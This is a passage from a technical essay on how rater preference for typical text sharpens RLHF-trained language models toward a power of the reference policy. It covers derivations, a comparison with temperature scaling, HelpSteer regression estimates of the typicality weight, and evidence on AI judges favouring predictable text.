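Write $\pi_\gamma$ for the power distribution on a tied set. For any two completions in the set,

$$\frac{\pi_\gamma(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\gamma(y_2\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Apple starts out four times as probable as plum. It becomes 16 times as probable at $\gamma=2$ and 1,024 times at $\gamma=5$. The normalising constant cancels from the ratio, so anyone with the two models' log-probabilities can check the rule on a single pair of completions.

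The rule multiplies every gap between log-probabilities by $\gamma$, so it changes wide gaps more than narrow ones. The fruit names are at most 1.4 nats apart, and an exponent of 1.5 would raise apple only from 40% to 47%. Longer texts can be much further apart. Talwar and colleagues note that alternative passages in a reasoning task differ by tens of nats. If two equally good answers are 20 nats apart, the same exponent adds another 10 nats, which multiplies the odds between them by about 22,000.

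### How fast the variety disappears

Let $\ell(y)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be a completion's log-probability under the reference policy, and let $Z_\gamma=\sum_y e^{\gamma\ell(y)}$ be the normalising constant, with the sum running over the tied set. Differentiating its logarithm gives the mean log-probability under the sharpened distribution:

$$\frac{d\log Z_\gamma}{d\gamma}=\frac{\sum_y \ell(y)\,e^{\gamma\ell(y)}}{Z_\gamma}=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\ell].$$

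Differentiating again, with the quotient rule, gives the variance:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\ell]}{d\gamma}=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\ell^2]-\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\ell]^2=\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\ell).$$

Mean log-probability therefore rises with the exponent, at a rate equal to its own variance. The entropy follows from $-\log\pi_\gamma(y\mid x)=\log Z_\gamma-\gamma\ell(y)$. Averaging both sides gives $H(\pi_\gamma)=\log Z_\gamma-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell]$. When this is differentiated, the two terms in $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell]$ cancel, leaving

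$$\frac{dH(\pi_\gamma)}{d\gamma}=-\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\ell).$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves both results for a classifier that chooses among a fixed list of labels, and the algebra is the same for a list of completions. It also shows that a higher exponent makes the distribution more concentrated by a broad class of measures, not only entropy. One of these is the probability that two independent samples are identical, which in the fruit example rises from 0.30 to 0.39 at $\gamma=2$ and 0.66 at $\gamma=5$.

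For the fruit names, the mean log-probability is −1.28 at $\gamma=1$, −1.14 at $\gamma=2$ and −0.99 at $\gamma=5$. It can never exceed −0.92, the log-probability of apple. The variance shrinks from 0.18 to 0.10 to 0.02 as apple gains probability. Entropy falls at a rate of $\gamma$ times the variance, which is 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 nats per unit of exponent at the three points. The decline doesn't slow at first because the increase in $\gamma$ makes up for the drop in variance.

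The same calculation explains why banana has a share of 0.30 at both $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=2$. As $\gamma$ increases, the logarithm of a completion's probability changes at the rate $\ell(y)-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell]$, so a completion gains share only while $\ell(y)$ is above the current mean. Banana's $\ell(y)$ is −1.20, which is above the mean at $\gamma=1$ but below it at $\gamma=2$, and its share peaks at 0.305 near $\gamma=1.5$. An answer that becomes slightly more common after mild sharpening can therefore become rare after strong sharpening.

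Because the variance sets the pace, one exponent changes different prompts by different amounts. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, express this as a distance: for $\gamma$ close to 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\gamma\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\frac{(\gamma-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\ell).$$

An exponent of 4 had widely varying effects across mathematics problems, with a far stronger effect on a few than on the rest. Mattei and Loureiro give an example where the effect is weak, with three outcomes at 40%, 35% and 25%. These probabilities are so close that reducing the effective number of outcomes from 2.9 to 2.5 takes an exponent of about 4.

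Converting a measured loss of entropy into an exponent therefore requires knowing how spread out the reference policy's log-probabilities were. If a model has lost most of its variety on one prompt and hardly any on another, a single value of $\gamma$ might fit both.

Mattei and Loureiro also show that, if a distribution has a single most probable outcome, raising it to a power is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence from the original, that lowers its entropy to a given level. If an aligned model has moved much further from its reference policy on a tied set than its loss of entropy requires, it must have changed in some way other than sharpening too.

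### Moving the exponent with α and β

Since $\gamma-1=\alpha/\beta$, the exponent rises linearly with the typicality weight $\alpha$ for a fixed $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a typicality weight of 0.1 gives the table's $\gamma=2$ row, and 0.4 gives the $\gamma=5$ row. Halving $\beta$ doubles $\gamma-1$, so a small reduction in $\beta$ raises $\gamma$ more when the penalty is already weak.

An exponent below 1 would require raters who dislike typical text. If $\alpha$ were $-\beta/2$, the exponent would be 0.5 and the aligned model would be more varied than its reference, as in the first row of the table. At $\alpha=-\beta$ all four fruits would be equally likely, and at lower values of $\alpha$ plum would be the most likely.

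### Why lowering the temperature is different

Sampling at temperature $1/\gamma$ applies the same power one token at a time. If every answer is a single token, the result is the power distribution, but for longer answers it generally isn't.

Suppose all completions are equally good, and the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, while B always has the same ending. The reference policy then gives each of the ten A completions a probability of 0.06 and the single B completion a probability of 0.4. At $\gamma=2$, the A completions have a combined weight of $10\times0.06^2=0.036$ and the B completion has a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$, so the power distribution starts with B 82% of the time. At temperature 1/2, the first token's weights are $0.6^2=0.36$ for A and $0.4^2=0.16$ for B, so A comes up 69% of the time, and its ten endings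 remain equally likely.

In this example, the power distribution reduces the effective number of completions from the reference policy's 7.8 to 2.5. The lower temperature raises it to 9.1, because it makes the model more likely to choose the token with more endings. Mattei and Loureiro built a two-token model in which entropy falls, rises and then falls again as the temperature goes down. Their result shows that lowering the temperature isn't guaranteed to make text less varied, though they leave open how much this matters in real language models.

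*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls token-by-token temperature scaling myopic. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) attributes its difference from the power distribution to the order of two operations. A token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the completions that continue from it. Lowering the temperature raises that sum to the power $\gamma$, whereas the power distribution raises each completion's probability to the power $\gamma$ before summing. Splitting the same total among many completions leaves the first result unchanged but greatly reduces the second.

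Karan and Du also work out when the two methods disagree about which of two tokens is better. Let one token have probability $\varepsilon$ and a single certain ending, and let the other have a higher probability $\varepsilon'$ divided equally among $N$ endings. A lower temperature always favours the more probable token. The power distribution favours the token with the certain ending whenever

$$\varepsilon>\frac{\varepsilon'}{N^{1-1/\gamma}}.$$

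With ten endings, $\gamma=2$ and $\varepsilon'=0.6$, the threshold is 0.19, so B would have beaten A even if B's probability had been 0.2, provided other tokens made up the remainder.

### The look-ahead factor

The gap between the two methods comes down to one factor. Let $h$ be the text so far, $a$ a possible next token and $z$ an ending that could follow it. The probability of $a$ and $z$ together is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid h,a)$. Raising this to the power $\gamma$ and summing over endings gives

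$$\pi_\gamma(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)^{\gamma}\;V_\gamma(a),\qquad V_\gamma(a)=\sum_{z}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid h,a)^{\gamma}.$$

The first part is sampling at temperature $1/\gamma$. The look-ahead factor $V_\gamma(a)$ measures how concentrated the possible endings are. For $\gamma$ above 1, it equals 1 if the ending is certain and is smaller otherwise. In the example, it is 1 for B and $10\times0.1^2=0.1$ for A. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.1 gives 0.036, the weight found above. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves this decomposition in general, and some later papers call the factor a twist.

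Tomihari and Sato write the factor in terms of the Rényi entropy of the endings, $H_\gamma(q)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\sum_z q(z)^\gamma$, a relative of ordinary entropy that also equals $\log n$ for $n$ equally likely outcomes. In that notation

$$V_\gamma(a)=e^{-(\gamma-1)H_\gamma(q_a)},$$

where $q_a$ is the distribution of endings after $a$. Each extra nat of uncertainty about what follows a token costs that token $\gamma-1$ nats, on top of what the lower temperature does. In the example the endings after A are $\log 10$ nats more uncertain than the ending after B, so the odds of A against B are ten times lower under the power distribution (0.225) than at temperature 1/2 (2.25).

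The disagreement is often milder. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), the more probable first token, at 0.6, also has the more predictable continuation. Its next token is 90% certain, compared with an even split after the alternative. Both methods make the 0.6 token more probable at $\gamma=2$, but the power distribution gives the alternative 21%, compared with 31% at temperature 1/2. If every possible next token had the same look-ahead factor, the factor would cancel and the two methods would agree at that step.

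In RLHF, the reward and the KL penalty both apply to whole completions, so the optimum includes the look-ahead factor. A network that reached this optimum would have to build the factor into its next-token probabilities, which is hard to do exactly because the factor is a sum over every possible ending. Samplers for power distributions only approximate it. Because of this factor, an aligned model could follow the sharpening formula perfectly and still not match its reference policy at a lower temperature.

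### The pull towards short completions

The look-ahead factor is largest when nothing remains to be decided, and an end marker leaves nothing to decide. The power distribution therefore tends to favour stopping early. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a short answer or a long one, which its first token settles. The short answer then involves 10 choices between two equally likely tokens, and the long one involves 20. There are 1,024 short answers and about a million long ones, so any particular long answer is 1,024 times less probable. The totals were equal before sharpening, but afterwards the odds in favour of a short answer are

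$$2^{10(\gamma-1)}\text{ to }1.$$

At $\gamma=2$, short answers are 1,024 times as likely as long ones. Even an exponent of 1.1 makes them twice as likely. A lower temperature would leave the odds at 50–50, because the two possible first tokens are equally likely.

When Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match a power distribution with an exponent of 4, Qwen2.5-7B-Base collapsed into overly short completions, but the instruction-tuned version did not. They suggest that chat training had given the instruction-tuned version a stronger prior on answer length. Potraghloo and colleagues found a related problem in a sampler that scores partly written answers. A finished answer keeps its score while the scores of unfinished answers keep falling, and in a controlled test this shortened the weighted average length by 25.9 tokens. They added a correction so that training would not teach the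 model to stop reasoning early.

Karan and Du's results are weak evidence against the pull toward short answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their sampler's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the ordinary model. But the sampler is approximate, and Talwar and colleagues argue that such samplers avoid very short answers because they don't reach the power distribution.

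In preference training, raters who value thoroughness can offset this pull, because true utility then rises with length.

### Predictions that data could contradict

The predictions below apply to equally good completions of one prompt, and they assume that the reference policy also measures typicality.

If two completions are tied in quality and the reference policy assigns one a higher probability, the aligned policy does too. A reversal too large to be explained by small differences in quality would be evidence against the sharpening model. Finding the same order would be only weak evidence for it, because any increasing function of the probabilities preserves their order, including many that are not powers.

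**All log-odds grow by the same factor.** Plotting the aligned policy's log-probabilities against the reference policy's should give a straight line with slope $\gamma$. This is a much stricter test than checking that completions keep the same order, since a curve or a different slope for rare completions would fail it. The comparison has to use whole completions, because the look-ahead factor can make individual tokens deviate from the line.

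Potraghloo and colleagues trained a small model towards a power distribution of a larger one, with an exponent of 4, and compared its next-token log-probabilities with those from before training. The median slope was 2.02 on text that the trained model had written, but only 1.21 on text from the starting model. So even training aimed directly at a power distribution did not produce a constant token-level slope. The researchers also found that the estimate becomes mostly noise where the starting model is nearly certain of the next token, because its log-probabilities vary too little there to fit a line.

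Zero raised to a positive power is still zero, so sharpening cannot create a completion that the reference policy could never produce. Language models rarely give any string a probability of exactly zero, so the useful prediction is about rare completions. If raters judge two completions equally good and the reference policy produces one a hundred times less often than the other, the gap must widen after training. When an aligned model's most common answer hardly ever appears in a large sample from the reference policy, either raters considered that answer better than the alternatives or something other than sharpening made it more likely.

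**Groups of completions can change rank.** People usually count jokes or ideas rather than exact strings, and sharpening can change the order of these groups even though it preserves the order of individual completions. Suppose one joke has ten wordings at 6% each and another has a single wording at 40%. These are the same numbers as for A and B, so at $\gamma=2$ the first joke falls from 60% of answers to 18%.

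Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the rate of change for a group of correct answers, and the same formula holds for any group. If the group's share is $P$, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\gamma}=P(1-P)\,\big(\mu_{\mathrm{in}}-\mu_{\mathrm{out}}\big),$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the mean log-probabilities inside and outside the group under the current distribution. The difference can change sign as $\gamma$ grows, so a group can gain at first and lose later, or the reverse. For very large exponents, the group that contains the single most probable completion wins, however small its total share was.

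Yang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems and reweighted them with an exponent of 4. For one model, the typical share of correct solutions rose from 43% to 46%, but they went from leading the most common wrong answer by 13 percentage points to trailing it by 7. The reweighting had moved probability towards correct solutions overall, but even more towards individual wrong solutions to which the model had assigned high probability.

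Variety can even increase when it is measured over groups of equivalent answers. Suppose a model tells two jokes. One has a single wording with a probability of 30%, and the other has one wording at 30% and four paraphrases at 10% each. Two random answers then tell different jokes 42% of the time. At $\gamma=2$ this rises to 48% because the paraphrases' combined share falls, even though the entropy over exact strings also falls. To predict how often an aligned model will tell each joke, one has to raise the probability of each wording to the power $\gamma$ before adding up the wordings of that joke.

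## Estimating the exponent from preference data

Developers choose the KL coefficient $\beta$, but the typicality weight $\alpha$ depends on the raters, so researchers have to estimate it from ratings. A positive estimate means that when two answers are equally good, raters tend to prefer the one with the higher probability under a base model.

### Why raters might favour typical text

Zhang and colleagues take the hypothesis from psychology. People tend to like things more after encountering them often (the mere-exposure effect), and they judge things more likely when examples come to mind easily (the availability heuristic). They also judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and they think less critically about information that fits their expectations (schema congruity).

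Ease of processing has the most direct connection to log-probability. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that people enjoy an object more when they can process it more easily, and they counted typical examples of a category as easy to process. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* found that a word's predictability under a language model has a logarithmic effect on how long people take to read it. An answer's log-probability is therefore a reasonable measure of how much effort it takes to read.

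But liking doesn't always keep rising with familiarity. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, in which liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989), which Zhang and colleagues cite in support of their hypothesis, reported three experiments consistent with people preferring products that differ moderately from their category to products that match it perfectly or differ from it extremely.

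For written text, the evidence is mixed. In *Predicting subjective ratings of affect and comprehensibility with text features*, readers of narrative poetry liked a page more the easier it was to understand, whereas earlier work on short emotional stories had found an inverted U, with liking highest at intermediate ease. The study suggests that a 19th-century poem may be hard enough that none of its pages seem too easy.

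If raters of model answers also prefer moderate familiarity, the typicality term is a curve, and the exponent varies between completions. A regression that is linear in typicality would then give an average slope for the kind of text in the data, which might not hold for much more or much less typical text.

### The HelpSteer regression

Estimating $\alpha$ requires ratings that separate how good an answer is from how much people liked it. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023) provides a dataset that comes close. About 200 contractors in the United States rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each answer on its own instead of comparing answers. One 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers, four per prompt.

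Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as true utility and helpfulness as the reward. From the training set they formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They then calculated each answer's average log-probability per token,

$$\bar\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x),$$

under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base, and fitted a logistic regression:

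$$P(y_1\text{ has the higher helpfulness rating})=\sigma\big(\hat\alpha\,[\bar\ell(y_1)-\bar\ell(y_2)]\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model for two answers whose rewards differ only in typicality, so the slope $\hat\alpha$ estimates the typicality weight. A second regression used 28,283 pairs, including pairs with different correctness ratings, and added the difference in correctness as a predictor.

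| Base model | Pairs | $\hat\alpha$ (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

All four estimates are many standard errors above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The effect on any one pair is modest. An odds ratio of 1.42 means that when one of two equally correct answers is one standard deviation more typical, it gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. But the preference is systematic, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it.

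The adjusted regressions have higher odds ratios because the pairs in them differ more in typicality, even though the slope $\hat\alpha$, which measures the preference per nat, is lower. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by $\hat\alpha$ gives the standard deviation of the typicality difference. With Llama, it is about 0.6 nats per token for the equally correct pairs and 1.3 for the larger set.

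A pair with equal helpfulness ratings has no winner, so this kind of regression would normally leave it out. Four answers to a prompt make six pairs, and HelpSteer contains more than 50,000 pairs, but the larger regression includes only 28,283. Ties in helpfulness could explain much of the difference. If so, the estimates apply only to pairs that raters scored differently, and they overstate the effect of typicality on an average pair of equally correct answers.

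### Preference rates on other datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure on four of them. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred answer was more likely under each of five base models, from Gemma-3-4B to Llama-3.1-70B. If typicality and preference were unrelated, the rate would be 50%.

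| Dataset | Raters | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | people | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | hybrid | 58.8% | 61.7% |

The paper's text reports an excess over chance of 4 to 12 percentage points, but the rates in its figure are 1.6 to 11.7 points above 50%. Two of the 20 rates, both for TL;DR, are less than 4 points above 50%. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest rate is consistent with no preference.

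The paper also describes the results as evidence about human annotators, although GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback and the Skywork labels combine human and AI judgments. One of the two datasets with only human ratings shows the weakest effect.

None of these rates controls for quality, so they would exceed 50% even with unbiased raters if better answers tended to be more probable. This is a particular concern for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in that dataset, compared with 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. Correctness therefore accounts for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness, which leaves little for typicality to explain on its own. This makes the HelpSteer regression much better evidence for a positive $\alpha$ than the four sets of rates.

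### From tokens to whole completions

The regression measures typicality per token, but the derivation of $\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$ uses the log-probability of the whole completion. Putting $\hat\alpha=0.57$ directly into the formula with $\beta=0.1$ gives an exponent of 6.7, which would be right only for completions one token long.

For answers of $L$ tokens, the total log-probability is $L$ times the average, so the weight on the total is $\hat\alpha/L$ and the exponent is

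$$\gamma=1+\frac{\hat\alpha}{\beta L},$$

assuming that the same base model is also the reference policy. The table applies this conversion to the Llama estimate of 0.57.

| $\beta$ | Unconverted exponent | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.06 | 1.006 |

HelpSteer's answers average 497 characters, or about 125 tokens at four characters per token. At that length, with $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is about 1.05.

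The difference determines whether typicality bias can explain why a model keeps telling the same joke. Suppose a reference policy tells one joke 5% of the time and each of 95 others 1% of the time, and all the jokes are equally good and 20 tokens long. An exponent of 6.7 would raise the leading joke to 99.8% of answers, but the converted exponent of 1.3 raises it only to about 8%. Near-total collapse would require a much stronger preference among raters than the one in HelpSteer, a much smaller $\beta$, or another cause that adds to the effect.

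A model's style can change a lot even when the exponent is close to 1. Suppose half of a model's stories are plain and half are odd, all equally good and equally long. Within each group, every story has the same average log-probability, and the plain stories are 0.6 nats per token more typical than the odd ones. The preference for typicality adds $0.57\times0.6=0.34$ to the reward of every plain story. With $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of a plain story by about 31, so plain stories go from 50% of the output to 97%, whatever their length. The relative odds within each group don't change, so the model can still tell as many different plain stories as before.

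Taken at face value, the HelpSteer estimate supports a shift towards generally predictable writing in long answers, but not an exponent large enough to concentrate probability on a few exact texts.

When answers differ in length, no single exponent describes the result, because $L$ takes a different value for each answer. Training can even reverse the order of two answers, which a power distribution with a positive exponent cannot do. Suppose a ten-token answer has an average log-probability of −2 nats per token and a hundred-token answer has an average of −0.25. Their total log-probabilities are −20 and −25, so the short answer starts 5 nats ahead. But the long answer's average is 1.75 nats per token higher, so with $\hat\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$ training adds about 10 nats to its log-odds against the short answer, which puts it about 5 nats ahead.

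HelpSteer's open licence allows anyone to refit the regression with total log-probability, but the result would be hard to interpret without also controlling for length. Short answers nearly always have higher total log-probabilities, while HelpSteer's raters found more detailed answers slightly more helpful (helpfulness had a correlation of 0.26 with verbosity). A fit on totals alone might even give log-probability a negative weight.

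If reading time rises with the negative logarithm of each word's probability, the total of these logarithms reflects the effort of reading the whole answer, and their average reflects the effort per word. Raters could respond to either, so we can't tell from the psychology which measure is right.

### Other explanations for a positive estimate

Two answers with the same correctness rating may still differ in quality, since the scale has only five levels. Suppose that, among equally rated answers, the remaining true utility rises by $\kappa$ on average for each extra nat per token of typicality. The regression then estimates roughly

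$$\hat\alpha\approx\alpha+\kappa.$$

Training on these ratings would favour typical text in both cases. But if raters prefer typical answers because they are clearer or more accurate, two equally good answers get equal rewards and training doesn't change their relative odds, so $\kappa$ cannot sharpen a set of tied answers.

Coherence is an obvious candidate for this hidden quality. Wang and colleagues used perplexity under a base model as an automatic measure of coherence. Perplexity is $e^{-\bar\ell}$, so it contains the same information as the typicality measure in the regression. When one of two texts had its sentences shuffled, perplexity under Llama 2 13B identified the shuffled one at least 98.5% of the time. What Zhang and colleagues interpret as a bias towards familiar text might therefore be a sensible preference for coherent text.

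HelpSteer's coherence ratings make this less likely but don't rule it out. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0%. The last three therefore add almost nothing. But the coherence ratings are as coarse as the correctness ratings, and most answers scored near the top. Adding coherence to the regression would be a simple further check.

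Length could also raise the estimate. The regression has no term for length, and raters had a mild preference for detail. If longer answers also had higher average log-probabilities, the typicality coefficient would include some of that preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes how easily length can affect the average. Without the writing prompt, the first few tokens of a story were very improbable because nothing indicated the topic. Short texts have fewer later tokens to offset this, and the one-word story "Silence" scored 6.2 nats of surprise per token. Conditioning on the prompt, as the regression's typicality term does, reduces the problem.

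HelpSteer's prompts may also affect the estimate. They average almost 2,500 characters because many supply a text and ask for a summary, a rewrite or an extract. An answer that stays close to the supplied text is likely to be both more probable and more faithful. Jokes and stories have no such link between probability and quality, so an estimate from HelpSteer may not apply to the creative tasks where output collapse matters most.

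The answers also covered a limited range of typicality, because the model that wrote them sampled each token only from the most probable options, which together made up 80% of the probability. The data therefore contain few very unusual answers, and the slope for such answers is an extrapolation.

A clean test would compare stories of equal quality that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs with Zephyr, an openly available 7-billion-parameter chat model. Asking it for a story with a probability below 10% didn't make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made them less predictable by 0.77 nats per token, but some of them stopped making sense. For example, one described a river on a map, then said that the river hadn't existed for centuries.

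They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read eight pairs from these two methods without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs and two raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests $\kappa$ is above zero for models of this size. It also shows how hard it is to measure $\alpha$ separately.

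### Quality does not rise steadily with likelihood

The $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ terms in the regression are both linear, but earlier research on text generation points to a curve. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which quality rises with a text's probability up to a point and then falls. One of these studies placed the turning point near the entropy of human writing, where a text is about as surprising as human writing usually is. Text tends to be incoherent when its probability is far below that point and dull or repetitive when it is far above.

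The HelpSteer estimates are positive on average, as they would be if most of the dataset's answers lay on the rising side of such a curve. They don't show whether the slope stays positive for the clichés at the top of the distribution. Under the sharpening model, a language model can collapse onto a single answer only if the slope is positive there too.

Tan and colleagues also found a relationship in aligned models that seems to contradict typicality bias. They sampled answers from an RLHF-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across large samples, average reward and average log-probability under the model before alignment had a correlation of −0.93, so samples with less typical text got higher rewards. Across individual answers, however, the correlation was positive, at 0.38.

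The negative correlation comes from the form of the optimum. Taking logarithms of the general solution for any reward gives

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}=\log\pi^*(y)+\log Z.$$

Over a large sample from $\pi^*$, the average of $\log\pi^*$ is very close to minus the entropy of $\pi^*$, which is a constant. The two averages on the left must therefore have nearly the same sum in every such sample, so when one is higher, the other is lower. This happens for any value of $\alpha$, including zero, so it is not evidence that raters dislike typical text.

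The positive correlation across individual answers is more relevant, because it shows that the reward model tended to score probable answers higher. But it mixes different prompts and doesn't hold quality fixed. Like the preference rates, it is consistent with a positive $\alpha$ but can't establish one.

### AI raters

Developers now often use language models as raters, and these models may favor predictable text more or less strongly than people do. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries of 100 news articles with those of human experts, using an older OpenAI model to measure perplexity. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it rated 2 had an average of 8.15. The corresponding averages for the experts' ratings were much closer,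 at 6.36 and 6.80.

The contrast between GPT-4 and the experts was smaller for factual consistency with the article, the rating closest to correctness. Between ratings of 2 and 5, average perplexity fell from 7.61 to 6.06 for GPT-4 and from 7.42 to 6.43 for the experts. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, while the experts' ratings showed no such pattern. A predictable article does not make its summary better, so this part of GPT-4's preference is hard to explain by the quality of the summaries.

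In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found a similar difference using pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Perplexity affected the choice of winner more for four of the six open models they first tested than it did for people, and the same was true of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later. For most judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models favour their own answers because those answers are familiar to them.

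Later work disputes that explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers into quarters by perplexity and found that judges still favoured their own answers within the lowest-perplexity quarter, clearly on programming tasks but only slightly on health questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing only the stated author of an answer changed the judges' scores.

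These results show that familiarity isn't the only source of self-preference, but judges could still separately prefer predictable text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives an idea of how strong this preference might be. In comparisons between answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for 9 to 16% of the variation.

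If AI raters favour text that is predictable to them, the typicality term becomes $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{judge}}$. The optimum on a tied set is then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\pi_{\mathrm{judge}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is generally not a power of the reference policy. A judge whose output became less varied in post-training could therefore make the trained model's output more like its own, even if the base model's output was different.

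That would be a more serious problem if post-training also taught judges to favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Every version wrote short stories for ten prompts and then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The models' stories became more predictable with post-training. Measured with the other family's base model, stories by the trained OLMo-2 versions had 7 to 9% less surprise per token than those by the base version. For Zephyr, the reduction was 24 to 25%.

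The judges changed much less. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how a story's predictability affected the probability that a model would judge it the better one, controlling for length. For the OLMo-2 base model, that probability rose by 5.7 percentage points for each additional nat per token of predictability. The increase was 4.8 points after supervised fine-tuning, 6.4 after DPO, and 6.9 for the final model. For Zephyr, the probability fell at every stage, by 2.4 points for the base model and 7.6 after DPO. Of the seven judges, only the OLMo-2 base model had an interval that excluded zero.

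The OLMo-2 judges' slopes are smaller than the slope for HelpSteer's human raters. The HelpSteer logistic slope of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 percentage points per nat per token when two answers are evenly matched, at least twice the figure for any OLMo-2 judge. The comparison is rough because HelpSteer covers different tasks and its raters scored answers one at a time.

With only ten prompts, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The upper 95% bound on how much training increased the preference for predictable stories was 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model's entire preference amounted to about 2.6 points on an average pair, so training could have roughly doubled it without the experiment detecting the change.

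The direction of the preference is uncertain too. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, and later stages produced more predictable stories, so a preference for predictability is hard to distinguish from a preference for the later stage's stories for other reasons. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for the stage, using only longer stories, the later OLMo-2 judges' preference for predictable text disappeared or slightly reversed.

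Training had a clearer effect on other habits. After training, judges from both families gave more weight to length when asked which story was more creative. They also became worse at telling a story from nonsense. Asked which was more creative, Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time, though it usually chose the original when asked which was better. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity could train a model to write longer text or nonsense, neither of which is typical text.

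## Checking the sharpening model against trained models' probabilities

Ratings can show that people favour typical text, but not whether training raised a model's reference policy to a power. That takes the trained model's own probabilities, which are harder to interpret than they look. If the reward can be anything, the general solution fits every aligned policy. For any policy $\pi$ whose answers the reference policy could also produce, set

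$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Putting this reward into the general solution gives back $\pi$ exactly. (DPO uses the same step to train without a separate reward model.) Splitting the reward into true utility and typicality doesn't help. Whatever exponent $\gamma$ someone proposes, the formula still fits if true utility is

$$r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

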